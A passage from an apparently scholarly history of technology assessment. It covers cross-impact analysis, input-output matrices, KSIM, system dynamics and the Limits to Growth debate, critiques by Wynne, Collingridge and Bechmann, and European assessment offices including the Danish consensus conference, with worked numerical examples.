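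Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, questioned the practice of the time and calculated limits that could replace the random simulation. In France, Michel Godet's version, SMIC, used an optimization program to correct the experts' answers while staying as close to them as possible. It then gave a probability for every combination of events, which for 10 events means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, points out that more than one set of corrected probabilities can fit equally well, so the set the program finds is partly arbitrary.

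### What the simulation adds

In Gordon's main example, on the chemical industry, experts put the probability of a falling return on conventional research at 0.20. They think this would drop to 0.05 if chemists could do much of their research on computers. When Gordon sets the probability of computerized research to 1 and runs the simulation, the probability of a falling return is 0.13.

The results differ because the program determines the outcomes of events in random order. In about half the plays, it gets to computerized research too late for that event to affect whether the return on research falls. The average of 0.20 and 0.05 is 0.125, almost exactly the published result. The same calculation gives nearly all the other figures in Gordon's two tests to within 0.01.

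| Event tested | Event affected | Initial probability | Experts' answer if tested event occurs | Average of the two | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computerized research | Falling return on research | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Computerized research | Move into textiles | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| More government intervention | Falling return on research | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
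| More government intervention | Computerized research | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Chains of influence thus added almost nothing in this example. Anyone who wanted to know what would follow if computerized research had already arrived should have used the experts' own figure of 0.05. The program should at least have decided the outcome of the tested event first. Readers should also treat small changes with caution, because with 1,000 plays, chance alone typically moves a probability of 0.15 by about 0.01.

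For n events, the experts must make n² − n judgements about pairs, or 90 for 10 events and 1,560 for 40. "The chances for falling asleep before completion are high", Gordon wrote. Because the judgements cover only pairs, they cannot express that a new technology will spread only when a law and a price change coincide. Gordon also considered it unproved that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones.

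Technology assessors soon heard of the method. In 1970 the Institute for the Future published Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer's *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems*, which included applications to technology assessment. In 1971 it published Enzer's *Cross-Impact Techniques in Technology Assessment*. The table of questions may have been more useful to assessors than the final probabilities, because working through it made a panel compare pairs of events that nobody would otherwise have considered together.

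### Adding up every path

Cross-impact analysis deals with events that either happen or do not, but a matrix (a table of numbers) can deal with quantities. The invented figures below describe the loop between roads, suburbs and cars. Each row gives the direct effect, in per cent, of a 1% increase in one quantity on the others.

| 1% more of | New roads | Suburban housing | Car ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
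| New roads | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Suburban housing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Car ownership | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Call this matrix A. It contains only effects with one step, so the effect of roads on car ownership is 0. Multiplying A by itself gives A², which contains the two-step effects. There the effect of roads on cars is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But more cars also lead to more roads, which start the sequence again. One full circuit has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the second time round adds 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, the third adds 0.00032, and so on. The total is

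0.2 + 0.008 + 0.00032 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.208

For a large matrix nobody has to trace the paths by hand, because

I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse on the right contains the sum of all the paths, however long.

In this example, an assessor who ignored the loop would underestimate the total effect by only 4%. With stronger links, the error is much larger. If each of the three links had a strength of 0.9, the first pass from roads to cars would be 0.81, but the total effect would be almost 3.

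The formula holds only if the later terms shrink towards zero, which requires every eigenvalue of A to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. If the links are 2, 1 and 1, each circuit doubles the effect and the sum grows without limit. A computer can still calculate the inverse, which gives the effect of roads on cars as 2/(1 − 2) = −2, so someone who did not check the eigenvalues would report that new roads reduce car ownership.

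The economist Wassily Leontief had built up this kind of calculation from the 1930s in his input-output analysis. In Leontief's tables, A contains the purchases that each industry makes from the others per dollar of output. If x is the total output of each industry and d is what final customers buy, then x = Ax + d, and so x = (I − A)⁻¹d. For example, suppose that a dollar's worth of steel requires 40 cents' worth of coal and a dollar's worth of coal requires 10 cents' worth of steel. To deliver $100 of steel to customers, the economy must produce about $104 of steel and $42 of coal. In 1970 Leontief extended the tables to pollution, which let an analyst count the smoke from the coal as well as from the steelworks. (Life-cycle assessment later used the same idea.)

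Leontief could take the figures from business records, which are much better than guesses. But the method assumes that industries keep buying in the same proportions, and a new technology often changes those proportions. It also adds up all the rounds of effects without showing when they happen. And it covers only effects that pass through purchases, so it could not have been used to study Coates's chain from television to divorce.

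### Structural analysis

Assessors who lacked figures could still write down which factors affected which. Godet's MICMAC method begins with a matrix of direct influences, often just ones and zeros. The row totals then show how many factors each factor affects, and the column totals show how many affect it. The analyst squares the matrix repeatedly. If the entries are ones and zeros, each new matrix counts longer chains of influence. The analyst stops when the ranking of factors by row or column total no longer changes.

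The loop from roads to cars, with two more factors added, shows how this can change the ranking. The last four columns give the number of paths of each length that start from a factor.

| Factor | Directly affects | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ownership | Suburban housing, congestion, new roads | 3 | 4 | 8 | 37 |
| Congestion | New roads, smog | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
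| Suburban housing | Car ownership | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| New roads | Suburban housing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Smog | None of the others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Congestion ranks second by direct influence but fourth when the analyst counts longer paths. Suburban housing then ranks second because it acts on car ownership, which affects nearly everything else. A planner looking for indirect effects would have a reason to examine housing policy.

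However, the ranking depends heavily on how the method counts paths. With ones and zeros, a weak influence counts as much as a strong one, and long paths do not lose weight as they do in the weighted example. Most of the eight-step paths go round the same loops more than once. The counts also do not show whether one factor helps or hinders another. Panula-Ontto objects that MICMAC ranks factors separately by direct and indirect influence, although both matter. He developed another method, EXIT, that combines them. Smog ranks last here only because the list of factors omits everything it harms. An assessor interested in health would have included illness in the list.

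### KSIM

In 1972 Julius Kane published KSIM, a simulation that a group could set up without much mathematics or data. The group chooses some variables, puts each on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores how strongly each one raises or lowers the others. The computer then moves forward in small steps. At each step, the new value of a variable x is

x(t + Δt) = x(t)^p, where p = (1 + Δt × total lowering influence)/(1 + Δt × total raising influence)

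Because x lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power below 1 makes it larger, and raising it to a power above 1 makes it smaller. The value always stays on the scale, and growth slows near the top, which produces an S-shaped curve.

The fax example in Mulder's reader has four variables, including the number of machines, which starts at 0.20. If we use only the long-term scores, the influences that raise the number of machines total 1.05 and those that lower it total 0.65. With a time step of 0.1, p is 1.065/1.105, or about 0.964, and the number of machines rises to 0.212. With a tax on only the longest documents, which the textbook would represent as a policy level of 0.2, it rises to 0.206. The full simulation also includes scores for how fast the other variables are changing.

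KSIM let a panel see the consequences of its opinions over time and try out a policy. But the scores had no units, so it was not obvious what a value of 0.4 meant. The textbook tells users to revise the model until the outcome is "satisfactory". It also advises checking the model against past data where possible, but says such data may be hard to find. Without that check, a group could revise the model until it matched its members' expectations, and would then learn little about unexpected effects.

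### Stocks, flows and delays

Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked on automatic control systems before he turned to management in the 1950s. He noticed that factories could swing between overtime and layoffs even when demand was fairly steady, because managers reacted late to changes in their stocks. His method, system dynamics, represents such problems with stocks, which accumulate, and flows, which fill or drain them:

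change in stock = inflow − outflow

Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. For example, a larger population has more births, and a full warehouse leads a manager to order less.

The method is well suited to delayed effects. Suppose a lake contains 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant and natural processes remove 5% of it each year. Factories release 100 tonnes a year at first, then cut this by 2 tonnes a year, so the releases end after 50 years.

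| Year | Releases (tonnes a year) | Removal (tonnes a year) | Amount in the lake (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 80 | 65 | 1,308 |
| 20 | 60 | 67 | 1,338 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | 1,198 |
| 40 | 20 | 48 | 956 |
| 50 | 0 | 33 | 652 |

Pollution in the lake keeps rising for about 16 years after the releases begin to fall, because more still enters than leaves. It peaks at 35% above its year 0 level and does not return to that level until year 38. If fish suffer only after ten years of exposure, the worst damage comes even later. A government that waited for the damage to peak before acting would be several decades late.

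Such a model calculates the delay from the amount in the lake, the releases and the rate of removal. Scientists can measure all three, so no expert has to estimate the delay directly. This is the method's greatest strength for physical effects. Social effects are harder to model because an analyst must still draw every loop and choose an equation for it.

### "The Limits to Growth"

Forrester's method became famous through a model of global problems. In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, scientists and officials worried about such problems, asked for a model of how they were connected. Forrester drafted one, and a team at MIT led by Dennis Meadows developed it into a larger model called World3. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens described the results for general readers in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

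The World3 model simulated how population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affected one another from 1900 to 2100. Population and industry grew exponentially, while farmland, resources and the capacity to absorb pollution were limited. Signs of shortage arrived late, so population and industry kept growing after they had exceeded what the environment could support. They then often collapsed instead of levelling off smoothly.

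| Run | What the team assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No major change in past relationships | Scarce resources weaken industry, and population later falls |
| More resources | Twice the initial resources | Growth lasts longer, then pollution reduces food and raises deaths |
| Pollution control | Ample resources and much cleaner industry | A shortage of farmland stops growth |
| Stabilized world | Limits on births and industrial growth from 1975, with new technology | Population and industry level off |

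The book presented these runs as patterns of behaviour that followed from the assumptions, not as forecasts of exact dates. Many readers nevertheless remembered it as a prediction that the world would soon run out of raw materials.

Part of the book's argument was simple arithmetic. If known reserves would last s years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a yearly rate r, they will last only

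ln(1 + rs)/r years

The book estimated that chromium reserves would last 420 years at the current rate of use. If use grew by 2.6% a year, they would last 95 years, and reserves five times as large would last only 154 years.

The book also contained a smaller model of DDT, which showed the delay more clearly. If the world began to reduce its use of DDT in 1970 and stopped in 2000, the amount in fish would go on rising for more than ten years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. The team had better grounds for these equations than for those in World3, because it was studying one substance with known physical processes.

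### The Sussex critique

In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit published a critique of *The Limits to Growth*, sold in the United States as *Models of Doom*. The economist Christopher Freeman called the study "Malthus with a computer", after Thomas Malthus, who had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. The group found that the study's results depended on a few pessimistic assumptions, particularly about technology. When they let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improve steadily, the projected collapse came much later or did not occur.

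The critics also thought the data were too poor for such a model, especially on pollution, and that global averages hid the differences between rich and poor countries. A food shortage in one region, for example, need not affect another. They also thought the model gave too little weight to the way higher prices could lead companies to find new deposits or use substitutes.

The MIT group replied that the Sussex group had applied reasoning about particular industries and materials to a problem that involved the whole system. They complained that the critics offered no alternative model and did not specify which social and technical changes would allow growth to continue. In their view, faster progress in one area would only bring the world to a different limit.

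The chromium figures show why the two sides could look at the same model and disagree. If technology reduces the chromium needed for each unit of output by 1% a year, the reserves last about 128 years instead of 95. At 2.6% a year, the savings cancel the growth in demand and the reserves last 420 years. At 2.9%, total use falls fast enough that they never run out. The conclusion depends on whether people can sustain a small yearly improvement for centuries, which nobody in 1973 could have measured.

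The Sussex group was therefore right that World3 could not establish that a collapse was likely. But the group's own more hopeful runs depended on an equally uncertain assumption, that improvement would continue in every important area at once. The MIT group could fairly ask for evidence of this. It was less convincing when it asked for a rival model, since a critic can show that a model is too sensitive to one assumption without having a better model.

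Supporters of cross-impact analysis raised another objection to system dynamics. *Cross-Impact Gaming Applied to Global Resources*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, criticizes the system dynamics approach to global resources for leaving out chance and for connecting only trends, not events such as wars or inventions that can change a trend suddenly. Some analysts tried to combine the two methods. According to Gordon, John Stover added cross-impacts to a system dynamics model of Uruguay's economy in 1975. The model could then include unexpected events, but only those the analyst had listed, and their probabilities still came from opinion.

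### Later comparisons with data

In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best, and the stabilized run did not fit. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared more recent data with four runs from a later version of World3. The closest were a run with twice the resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and a run with rapid technical progress, in which technology prevents the worst of the decline.

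These results count against the critics' view that the book had already failed because the world did not run out of resources by 2000. None of the model's runs had shown resources running out by then. The results are much weaker evidence for a collapse, because most runs show similar growth until about 2020 and diverge only afterwards. Both researchers also had to use substitutes for some of the model's variables, such as carbon dioxide for persistent pollution. Herrington's two best-fitting runs end very differently, so data up to 2020 could not settle the argument about technology that began in 1973.

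## What assessors used, and what critics said

Most technology assessors in the 1970s ignored Delphi, KSIM and similar techniques. For *Frameworks and Factors Affecting Integration Within Technology Assessments* (1978), Rossini, Porter and colleagues studied all 24 assessments on which the National Science Foundation (NSF) had spent $120,000 or more by 1976. The subjects ranged from offshore oil to metric conversion. The researchers interviewed 58 participants, usually one at a time and for about 90 minutes. Two readers who had not interviewed anyone on a project then scored its report from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

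Participants who ignored the techniques thought these methods repackaged what a team already knew and gave a false impression of precision. Others used one or two sparingly to organize their material. The smallest group welcomed the techniques because numbers made a study look legitimate. When members of the same team disagreed about the techniques, they usually had serious trouble combining their analyses.

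Several of the 24 teams built computer models of economic relationships, including those that studied no-fault car insurance and new kinds of car engine, and the hail suppression team used a model of national agriculture. Most assessors avoided methods for turning opinions into numbers, but the United Nations University history is too broad when it concludes from this survey that they seldom used any of the recommended quantitative techniques. *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight* (van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling, 2009) makes the opposite mistake when it says that early assessments focused on statistical and mathematical models. It also cites Dylander, who found in 1980 that assessors relied mainly on published literature and expert opinion, which agrees better with the interviews.

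The experts often gave opinions outside their own field. In Coates's television chain, for example, an electronics engineer would be estimating the effect on divorce. Several teams had no senior social scientist, and one project leader called social impact assessment "dreaming". Scientists and engineers were nevertheless more confident about social effects than social scientists were about future technologies.

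Rossini and colleagues were mainly interested in how well a team combined its disciplines. This matters for indirect effects because they often cross from one field into another, as when an economic change leads to a political one. If an economist and a political scientist write separate chapters, neither may notice the link. The reports averaged about 2.7 out of 5 for integration. Ten projects whose leaders encouraged discussion averaged 3.27, compared with 2.14 for seven with authoritarian leaders. Two readers gave the scores, and they agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.64). The scores also don't measure whether a report was correct.

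### The survey by Lemons and Porter

Lemons and Porter published a later survey in 1992, and Porter summarized it in 1995. Fourteen respondents described 157 studies in developed countries, and five described 28 studies in developing ones. Expert opinion was the most common method in both groups, used in at least 72% of the studies. Monitoring, or gathering what is already known about a technology and its surroundings, was also among the most common. The average study combined 3.3 methods in developed countries and 4.2 in developing ones.

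The number of studies makes these figures look more reliable than they are. Respondents in the developed countries each described an average of about 11 studies, so a few people's habits could change the percentages considerably. Five respondents are too few to represent the developing world. The figures also average three periods, and respondents were still planning the studies in the last one, 1990–94. "Expert opinion" could mean a telephone call or a multi-round Delphi study.

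Both surveys found that assessors relied heavily on judgement, although one used interviews about completed or nearly completed projects and the other asked about methods directly. The surveys were not fully independent, since Porter worked on both.

### Why judgement won

The formal methods needed data that assessors did not have. Rossini and colleagues observed that modellers sometimes went to questionable lengths to invent missing figures, and that models that needed numbers could seldom include qualitative information. Non-economists complained that the economists on their teams asked for unobtainable data and dismissed effects that had no price. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025), the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn listed problems that no method had solved. For example, assessors had no objective way to choose which of countless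 possible effects to study, or to weigh a death against a loss of income.

Time and money were short as well. A team usually needed to repeat its analysis after the members had read one another's work, but few budgets allowed for this. In large research companies, a project leader had to buy hours from other divisions, and some leaders finished the report alone. Team members were generally chosen because they were available and had the right speciality. Such teams would have struggled to find the time and money for a cross-impact study of 40 events, which required 1,560 judgements about pairs.

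Some teams also worked in a way that discouraged specialized techniques. In Don Kash's group at the University of Oklahoma, which wrote the successful study of offshore oil, each member drafted a section, the team discussed it, and someone else, often a non-expert, rewrote it. Everyone had to understand everything in the final report. This helped the team see connections between fields, but it ruled out any method that only one member could follow.

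Clients had little reason to object to broad assessments. In a University of Michigan survey that Rossini and colleagues cite, 80% of those who produced or used assessments thought it essential or very useful to combine disciplines. Officials wanted a report that covered the issues they would have to argue about. Writers of environmental impact statements had a legal reason to prefer breadth, because opponents could most easily sue over an omitted effect. The United Nations University history describes the result as catalogues of every conceivable effect, with little indication of which ones mattered.

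The assessors who rejected formal techniques had a reasonable argument. In Gordon's example of cross-impact analysis, the simulation mostly returned averages of the numbers the experts had supplied. But critics can at least dispute a written estimate. When a team relied on discussion, readers could not easily tell how likely it thought an effect was, or whose opinion had prevailed.

### Were the forecasts right?

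Nobody knows how accurate technology assessments have been overall. *Evaluation designs for technology assessments and forecasts* (1977) argued that their value could not remain "a matter of faith". It proposed evaluating individual studies and comparing several, either by a plan made in advance or after the fact. In 1995, Porter wrote that there was still no research base on how valid assessments were or which methods worked best. In the 1970s, the NSF had paid for research on how assessors worked and whether anyone used their reports, but most of the long-range forecasts could not yet be checked.

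The housewives on Bell Canada's Delphi panel correctly predicted that people would order many kinds of goods from home. According to IAIA, Whirlpool foresaw permanent-press fabrics, which need little ironing, and adapted its washers and dryers in time to gain an advantage over competitors. Whirlpool misjudged the reaction to its trash compactor, but it had not made a full assessment of that product, so the failure is not evidence against assessment. Companies and historians tend to remember striking successes and failures, so these stories are a poor guide to how well assessments usually work.

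Political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's retrospective assessment, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), was more systematic. It compared predictions made about the telephone between 1876 and 1940 with what happened. Some forecasters had foreseen a good deal, especially those who understood both the engineering and the market. They were mostly inventors, businessmen and journalists, so the book is evidence that people can foresee a technology's effects, but it does not show how well professional assessors did.

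The list of 24 NSF projects suggests another difficulty in testing the assessors' forecasts. Electronic funds transfer and mobile telecommunications became part of daily life, but hail suppression, earthquake prediction, a hydrogen economy and American conversion to the metric system did not arrive in the following decades, at least not on the scale the assessors were asked to consider. A forecast of how people would react to reliable earthquake predictions cannot be tested until such predictions exist. Scoring only the assessments of technologies that succeeded would test a selected part of the assessors' work.

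People can test the accuracy of warnings by counting false alarms as well as hits, which weakens the defence, made by IAIA, that accuracy is the wrong standard because assessors aimed only to give warnings. Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies will cause serious harm that nobody has noticed yet. An assessor warns about 8 of them, but also about 27 of the 90 harmless ones. The assessor has caught 80% of the dangers, but only 23% of the warnings (8 of 35) are correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. These odds might justify a cheap monitoring programme but not a ban.

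### Political choices in technical form

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, attacked technology assessment in a 1975 article, "The rhetoric of consensus politics". He was reacting to the idea that experts could establish a technology's consequences before the political argument began. As Harvey Brooks described this ideal in 1976, an assessment would forecast the full range of possible consequences, at least as probabilities, and politicians would then choose between policies.

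Wynne thought American intellectuals and officials were anxious for political consensus and hoped science could provide it. As Van Zwanenberg and colleagues explain the criticism, a team makes political choices before it collects any facts, when it decides what the problem is, how widely to look, which effects count and which methods suit them. For example, a team that assesses only supersonic airliners never compares them with trains. If the team presents its findings as technical, readers may accept these choices without noticing them.

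Assessors partly admitted this. Rossini and colleagues wrote that a team could set the limits of a study to favour one point of view. On nuclear power, for example, electricity executives and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, were likely to disagree. Relying on judgement made the problem worse, because an unrecorded choice is harder to challenge than a number in a table.

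Some critics went further and argued that technical disputes are only struggles for power in which each side uses science as a weapon. The United Nations University history answers them with the philosopher Larry Laudan's argument that politics influences a scientific field less as the evidence accumulates. By the late 1980s, for instance, a chemical company could no longer plausibly deny that CFCs destroyed ozone, whatever its interests.

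This is a good answer to the extreme view but a weak one to Wynne. Assessors are supposed to work early, when there is little evidence and, by Laudan's own reasoning, politics has the most influence. More evidence about airliners also cannot settle whether the subject ought to be airliners or transport. A better reply is that somebody has to set the limits of any study, and that assessors can state their choices openly and test alternatives. *Experiments in Technology Assessment for International Development* describes a broader version of this, in which the team considers several definitions of the problem, includes non-technical options and uses more than one method. (Participatory assessment, which brings in people outside the expert group, developed partly in response to the same criticism.)

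### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course and that society has to adapt to it. Critics said that assessors who started from a machine and worked out its effects were assuming this. Majone (1977), in *Technology Assessment in a Dialetic Key*, used examples from medical care, nuclear power and broadcasting to argue that institutions determine the effects as much as engineers do. Institutions also influence which alternatives inventors consider, how people settle disputes about the consequences, and how efficiently a project runs.

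The criticism combines two claims. One is the familiar point that a machine's effects depend on the society that uses it. The other is that technology and society change each other as they develop. Engineers, customers and governments influence a machine's design, so the machine itself could have been different. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, quoted by Van Zwanenberg and colleagues, made this second claim in 2002, writing that consequences do not come from "the static attributes of a fully formed technology".

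In principle, the assessors of the 1970s had an answer to the first claim. In 1969, the National Academies had defined the automobile as a system that included roads, insurance and accident law. Rossini and colleagues defined impacts as results of the interaction between a technology and its context, and wanted teams to forecast both. The hail suppression team did this by including state law in its forecast of which regions would adopt cloud seeding.

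This answer to the charge of determinism was less convincing in practice. Studying the context mostly requires social science, which was the weakest part of many assessments. A team might spend months studying an engine and then rely on common sense about the institutions around it. The charge therefore fits the work of many teams better than the instructions in their manuals.

The second claim is harder to answer within an ordinary assessment. If the designers can still change the technology, a forecast of its effects is partly a forecast of their decisions, which the assessment may influence. Porter cites Erik Baark, who separated assessors who treat the course of a technology as more or less given from those who try to influence it. Baark put both regulators and promoters in the first group, though they want opposite things. The second group includes the practitioners of constructive assessment,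 who work with designers.

But the people who ask for an assessment may not be able to make every choice that a society can. A small country that imports its cars has little influence on their design, and can reasonably take that design as given when it plans its roads. Determinism can therefore be a sensible working assumption for a particular client over a short period, even though it is a poor theory of history.

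### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why assessing a technology early, while it is still open to change, often fails. Control is easy before people know enough to justify it, but slow and expensive afterwards. The judges in the breeder reactor case had faced this timing problem, which is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

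Collingridge wrote that a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could still have planned towns differently, but they had no way of knowing about smog. By the time people learned about smog, millions lived in suburbs and needed a car to get to work. Change had become hard because other technologies, businesses and habits depended on the car.

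Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He wanted decision makers to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer choices whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. That meant keeping alternatives available and being wary of projects that take many years to build or come only in very large units.

An invented example shows what this preference is worth. A city can build one large plant for $100 million or several small ones for $110 million. If a serious side effect comes to light, replacing the large plant will cost another $200 million, while changing the small ones will cost $20 million. If p is the probability of such a side effect, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

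large plant: 100 + 200p

small plants: 110 + 20p

The two are equal when 180p = 10, so the small plants are the better choice if p is more than about 0.056. The city can choose them without knowing what the side effect will be, as long as it thinks the chance of one is above about 5.6%. Collingridge would have objected that decision makers often cannot estimate even this probability, but the example shows that they may need little foresight.

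The Academy of Sciences panel had already recommended in 1969 that projects should leave room to change course. The panel treated this as one principle among several, but Collingridge made it the main task because he was more pessimistic about forecasts. His remedy has drawbacks, since small units may be less efficient and a government that keeps several technologies alive pays for some it will never use.

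The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. The planners of the supersonic transport knew about the sonic boom before anyone had built the aircraft, and Congress was able to stop the project. At the other extreme, even an easy correction may come too late. Suppose a shipyard in 1943 could have replaced asbestos in a day at no cost. Doctors already knew that the dust could scar the lungs, but most of the cancers appeared only decades later. If the shipyard had waited for the cancers, stopping would not have helped the people who had already breathed the dust. For such delayed effects, people need to be able to reverse the harm, not just the decision.

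### Is early warning possible?

In 1994 Gotthard Bechmann, a German social scientist, asked whether early warning was the "Achilles' heel" of technology assessment. In his essay, which Grunwald and colleagues also reprint, he treats unintended side effects as the field's real subject. Inventors and promoters point out the benefits "free of charge", he wrote, with reliable data to support them. Assessors are therefore left with the harder task of giving early warning of side effects.

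Bechmann thought that assessors could rarely predict these effects exactly. An astronomer predicts an eclipse from laws and a few measurements, but there are no comparable laws of social change. Researchers had not agreed on how to measure technical progress, and could not separate its effect on employment from that of the business cycle. He also took up the economic historian Knut Borchardt's argument that forecasting is easy when little changes, but hardly anyone wants forecasts then. People want them most in turbulent times, when past experience is least reliable.

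Time horizons make this worse. In energy, for example, Bechmann expected it to take about ten years to reduce dependence on imported oil, and a generation or so to deal with shrinking oil and gas reserves. The combined problem of running out of fossil fuels and changing the climate by burning them extended over about a century. A government has to act on all of these at once, although it knows much less about the distant effects than about the near ones.

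Bechmann thought that assessors get little recognition even when their warnings are correct. If people ignore a warning and the harm occurs, the warning was useless. If they act on it, Merton's problem of self-defeating predictions arises, and the assessor cannot prove that there was any danger. Bechmann also cited Volker von Prittwitz, who had found that governments often act on an environmental danger only after the worst of it has passed.

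Bechmann wanted assessors to keep forecasting. He suggested that they study how technology and society are changing, watch for bottlenecks and contradictions, and estimate the limits within which a development is likely to stay. A forecast can also expose the assumptions behind a decision, so that people can debate and revise them. These uses are valuable but more modest than the early warning Daddario's subcommittee had asked for in 1966. If assessors set the limits wide enough to be confident in them, the limits may be too wide to help a legislator decide how to vote.

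Bechmann overstates the paradox about successful warnings, because people may act on a warning in one place and not in another. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. In West Germany, where Chemie Grünenthal was already selling the drug, thousands of children were born with damaged limbs, while the United States had only a small number of cases. Kelsey had been worried mainly about nerve damage and had not predicted the birth defects, but comparing the two countries showed what her caution had prevented. No such comparison is possible for CFCs, which spread through the whole atmosphere whichever country releases them.

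## The closure of the US office and the turn to public participation

European parliaments began to set up assessment offices in the 1980s. By then Wynne and Collingridge had attacked the idea that experts could work out a technology's effects in advance and hand the results to politicians. The new offices shared OTA's main purpose, to give legislators advice that did not come from the government, but they divided the work differently.

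| Country | Office | Started | Who does the assessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST) | 1983 | Deputies and senators, who hold hearings and write the reports |
| Denmark | Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Panels of citizens as well as experts |
| Netherlands | Netherlands Organization for Technology Assessment, now the Rathenau Institute | 1986 | Its own researchers, who also have to encourage public debate |
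| Britain | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | 1989 | A small staff and visiting fellows, who mostly write short briefings |
| Germany | Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) | 1990 | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract to parliament |

OTA wrote long reports for committees that could draft their own laws and budgets. In most European countries the government commands a majority in parliament and writes most of the bills, so an office that served only committees would have had less influence. This may be why the Danish and Dutch offices also addressed the public.

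The Europeans were also more willing to give advice. John Gibbons, OTA's director from 1979 to 1993, held that an assessment should tell Congress what it could do, but not what it should do. According to the Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute that reviewed the field with partners from across Europe, European assessments generally end in concrete recommendations. The institute thought Gibbons's separation of options from advice could not last, because assessors make value judgements whenever they decide which effects are relevant. In 1991 the German engineers' professional association tried to state such judgements openly by listing eight values for assessing a technology, including economic efficiency, safety, health, environmental quality and the development of the individual.

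In 1990 the offices formed the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which by Clarke's count has 14 full members and 11 associates. In 2013 its then 17 members described their methods, and Clarke searched the descriptions for signs of public involvement. Only the British entry clearly mentioned any. POST had co-sponsored the country's first two consensus conferences, on genetically modified food and radioactive waste. The Polish office wrote that it did not consult the public. Clarke relied on a few search words, such as "engagement", and found only "education of the general public" at the Danish Board, which had pioneered the consensus conference. The search therefore understates participation in at least one country, but it suggests that a few offices specialised in participation while most went on consulting experts.

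### The Danish consensus conference

*Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces the Danish method to an American method from 1977, in which a panel of experts assessed a medical technology. The Danish Board of Technology replaced the experts on the panel with ordinary citizens and called the experts as witnesses instead. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) describes panels of 12 to 16 people.

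1. The Board chose a controversial topic, preferably one that parliament would soon have to deal with, and appointed a planning group with differing views.
2. It recruited citizens with no professional stake in the topic and mixed them by age, sex, occupation and region.
3. The panel met for two weekends. Its members studied background material, wrote the questions they wanted answered and helped choose the witnesses.
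4. At a public conference lasting three or four days, experts and interest groups answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them.
5. The panel withdrew to write its report. Witnesses could correct factual errors in the draft but could not change its conclusions.
6. The panel presented the report to politicians and journalists.

The panel was supposed to reach its conclusions by discussion, without voting or bargaining. It also had more control over what was discussed than the public had in most consultations. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) points out that the citizens set the agenda. This partly answered Wynne's complaint that experts make political choices when they decide which effects to study, although the Board still chose the topic.

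In 1989 a panel considered food irradiation, which kills germs and insects with radiation. The Danish parliament then adopted a policy against irradiated food, except dry spices, and Denmark has kept to it. The link between the panel and the policy is about as clear as any assessment can show, but the panel may not have caused the decision. Germany adopted nearly the same rule without a consensus conference, so Danish politicians might have done so too.

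A 1992 panel on the genetic manipulation of animals better shows how the method deals with unintended effects. According to an essay from the Context Institute, the panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment, and these conclusions influenced later legislation. The technique and many of its biological side effects could be the same in both cases, so a list of side effects would not have produced this verdict. Citizens can tell an assessor which effects they would accept, and for what purpose, but they cannot supply facts that nobody has discovered, such as DDT's effect on eggshells, which was unknown in 1945.

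Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide from a British charity, warns that the conferences are expensive and that so small a sample may exclude minorities. A short calculation shows how easily this happens. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the organizers choose 14 people at random, the probability that the panel contains no member of the group is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

The organizers can reserve a seat for such a person, but one person can hardly represent everyone in the group. The Europäische Akademie reports another objection: discussions with the public may weaken the scientific part of an assessment, which needs close collaboration between disciplines and strict quality control. This seems to be more a problem of time and money than of principle, since a team could finish its scientific study before the citizens meet.

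The Danish government ended the Board's funding in 2011 despite the Board's international reputation. A private foundation with a similar name took over some of its work.

### Bringing users and critics into design

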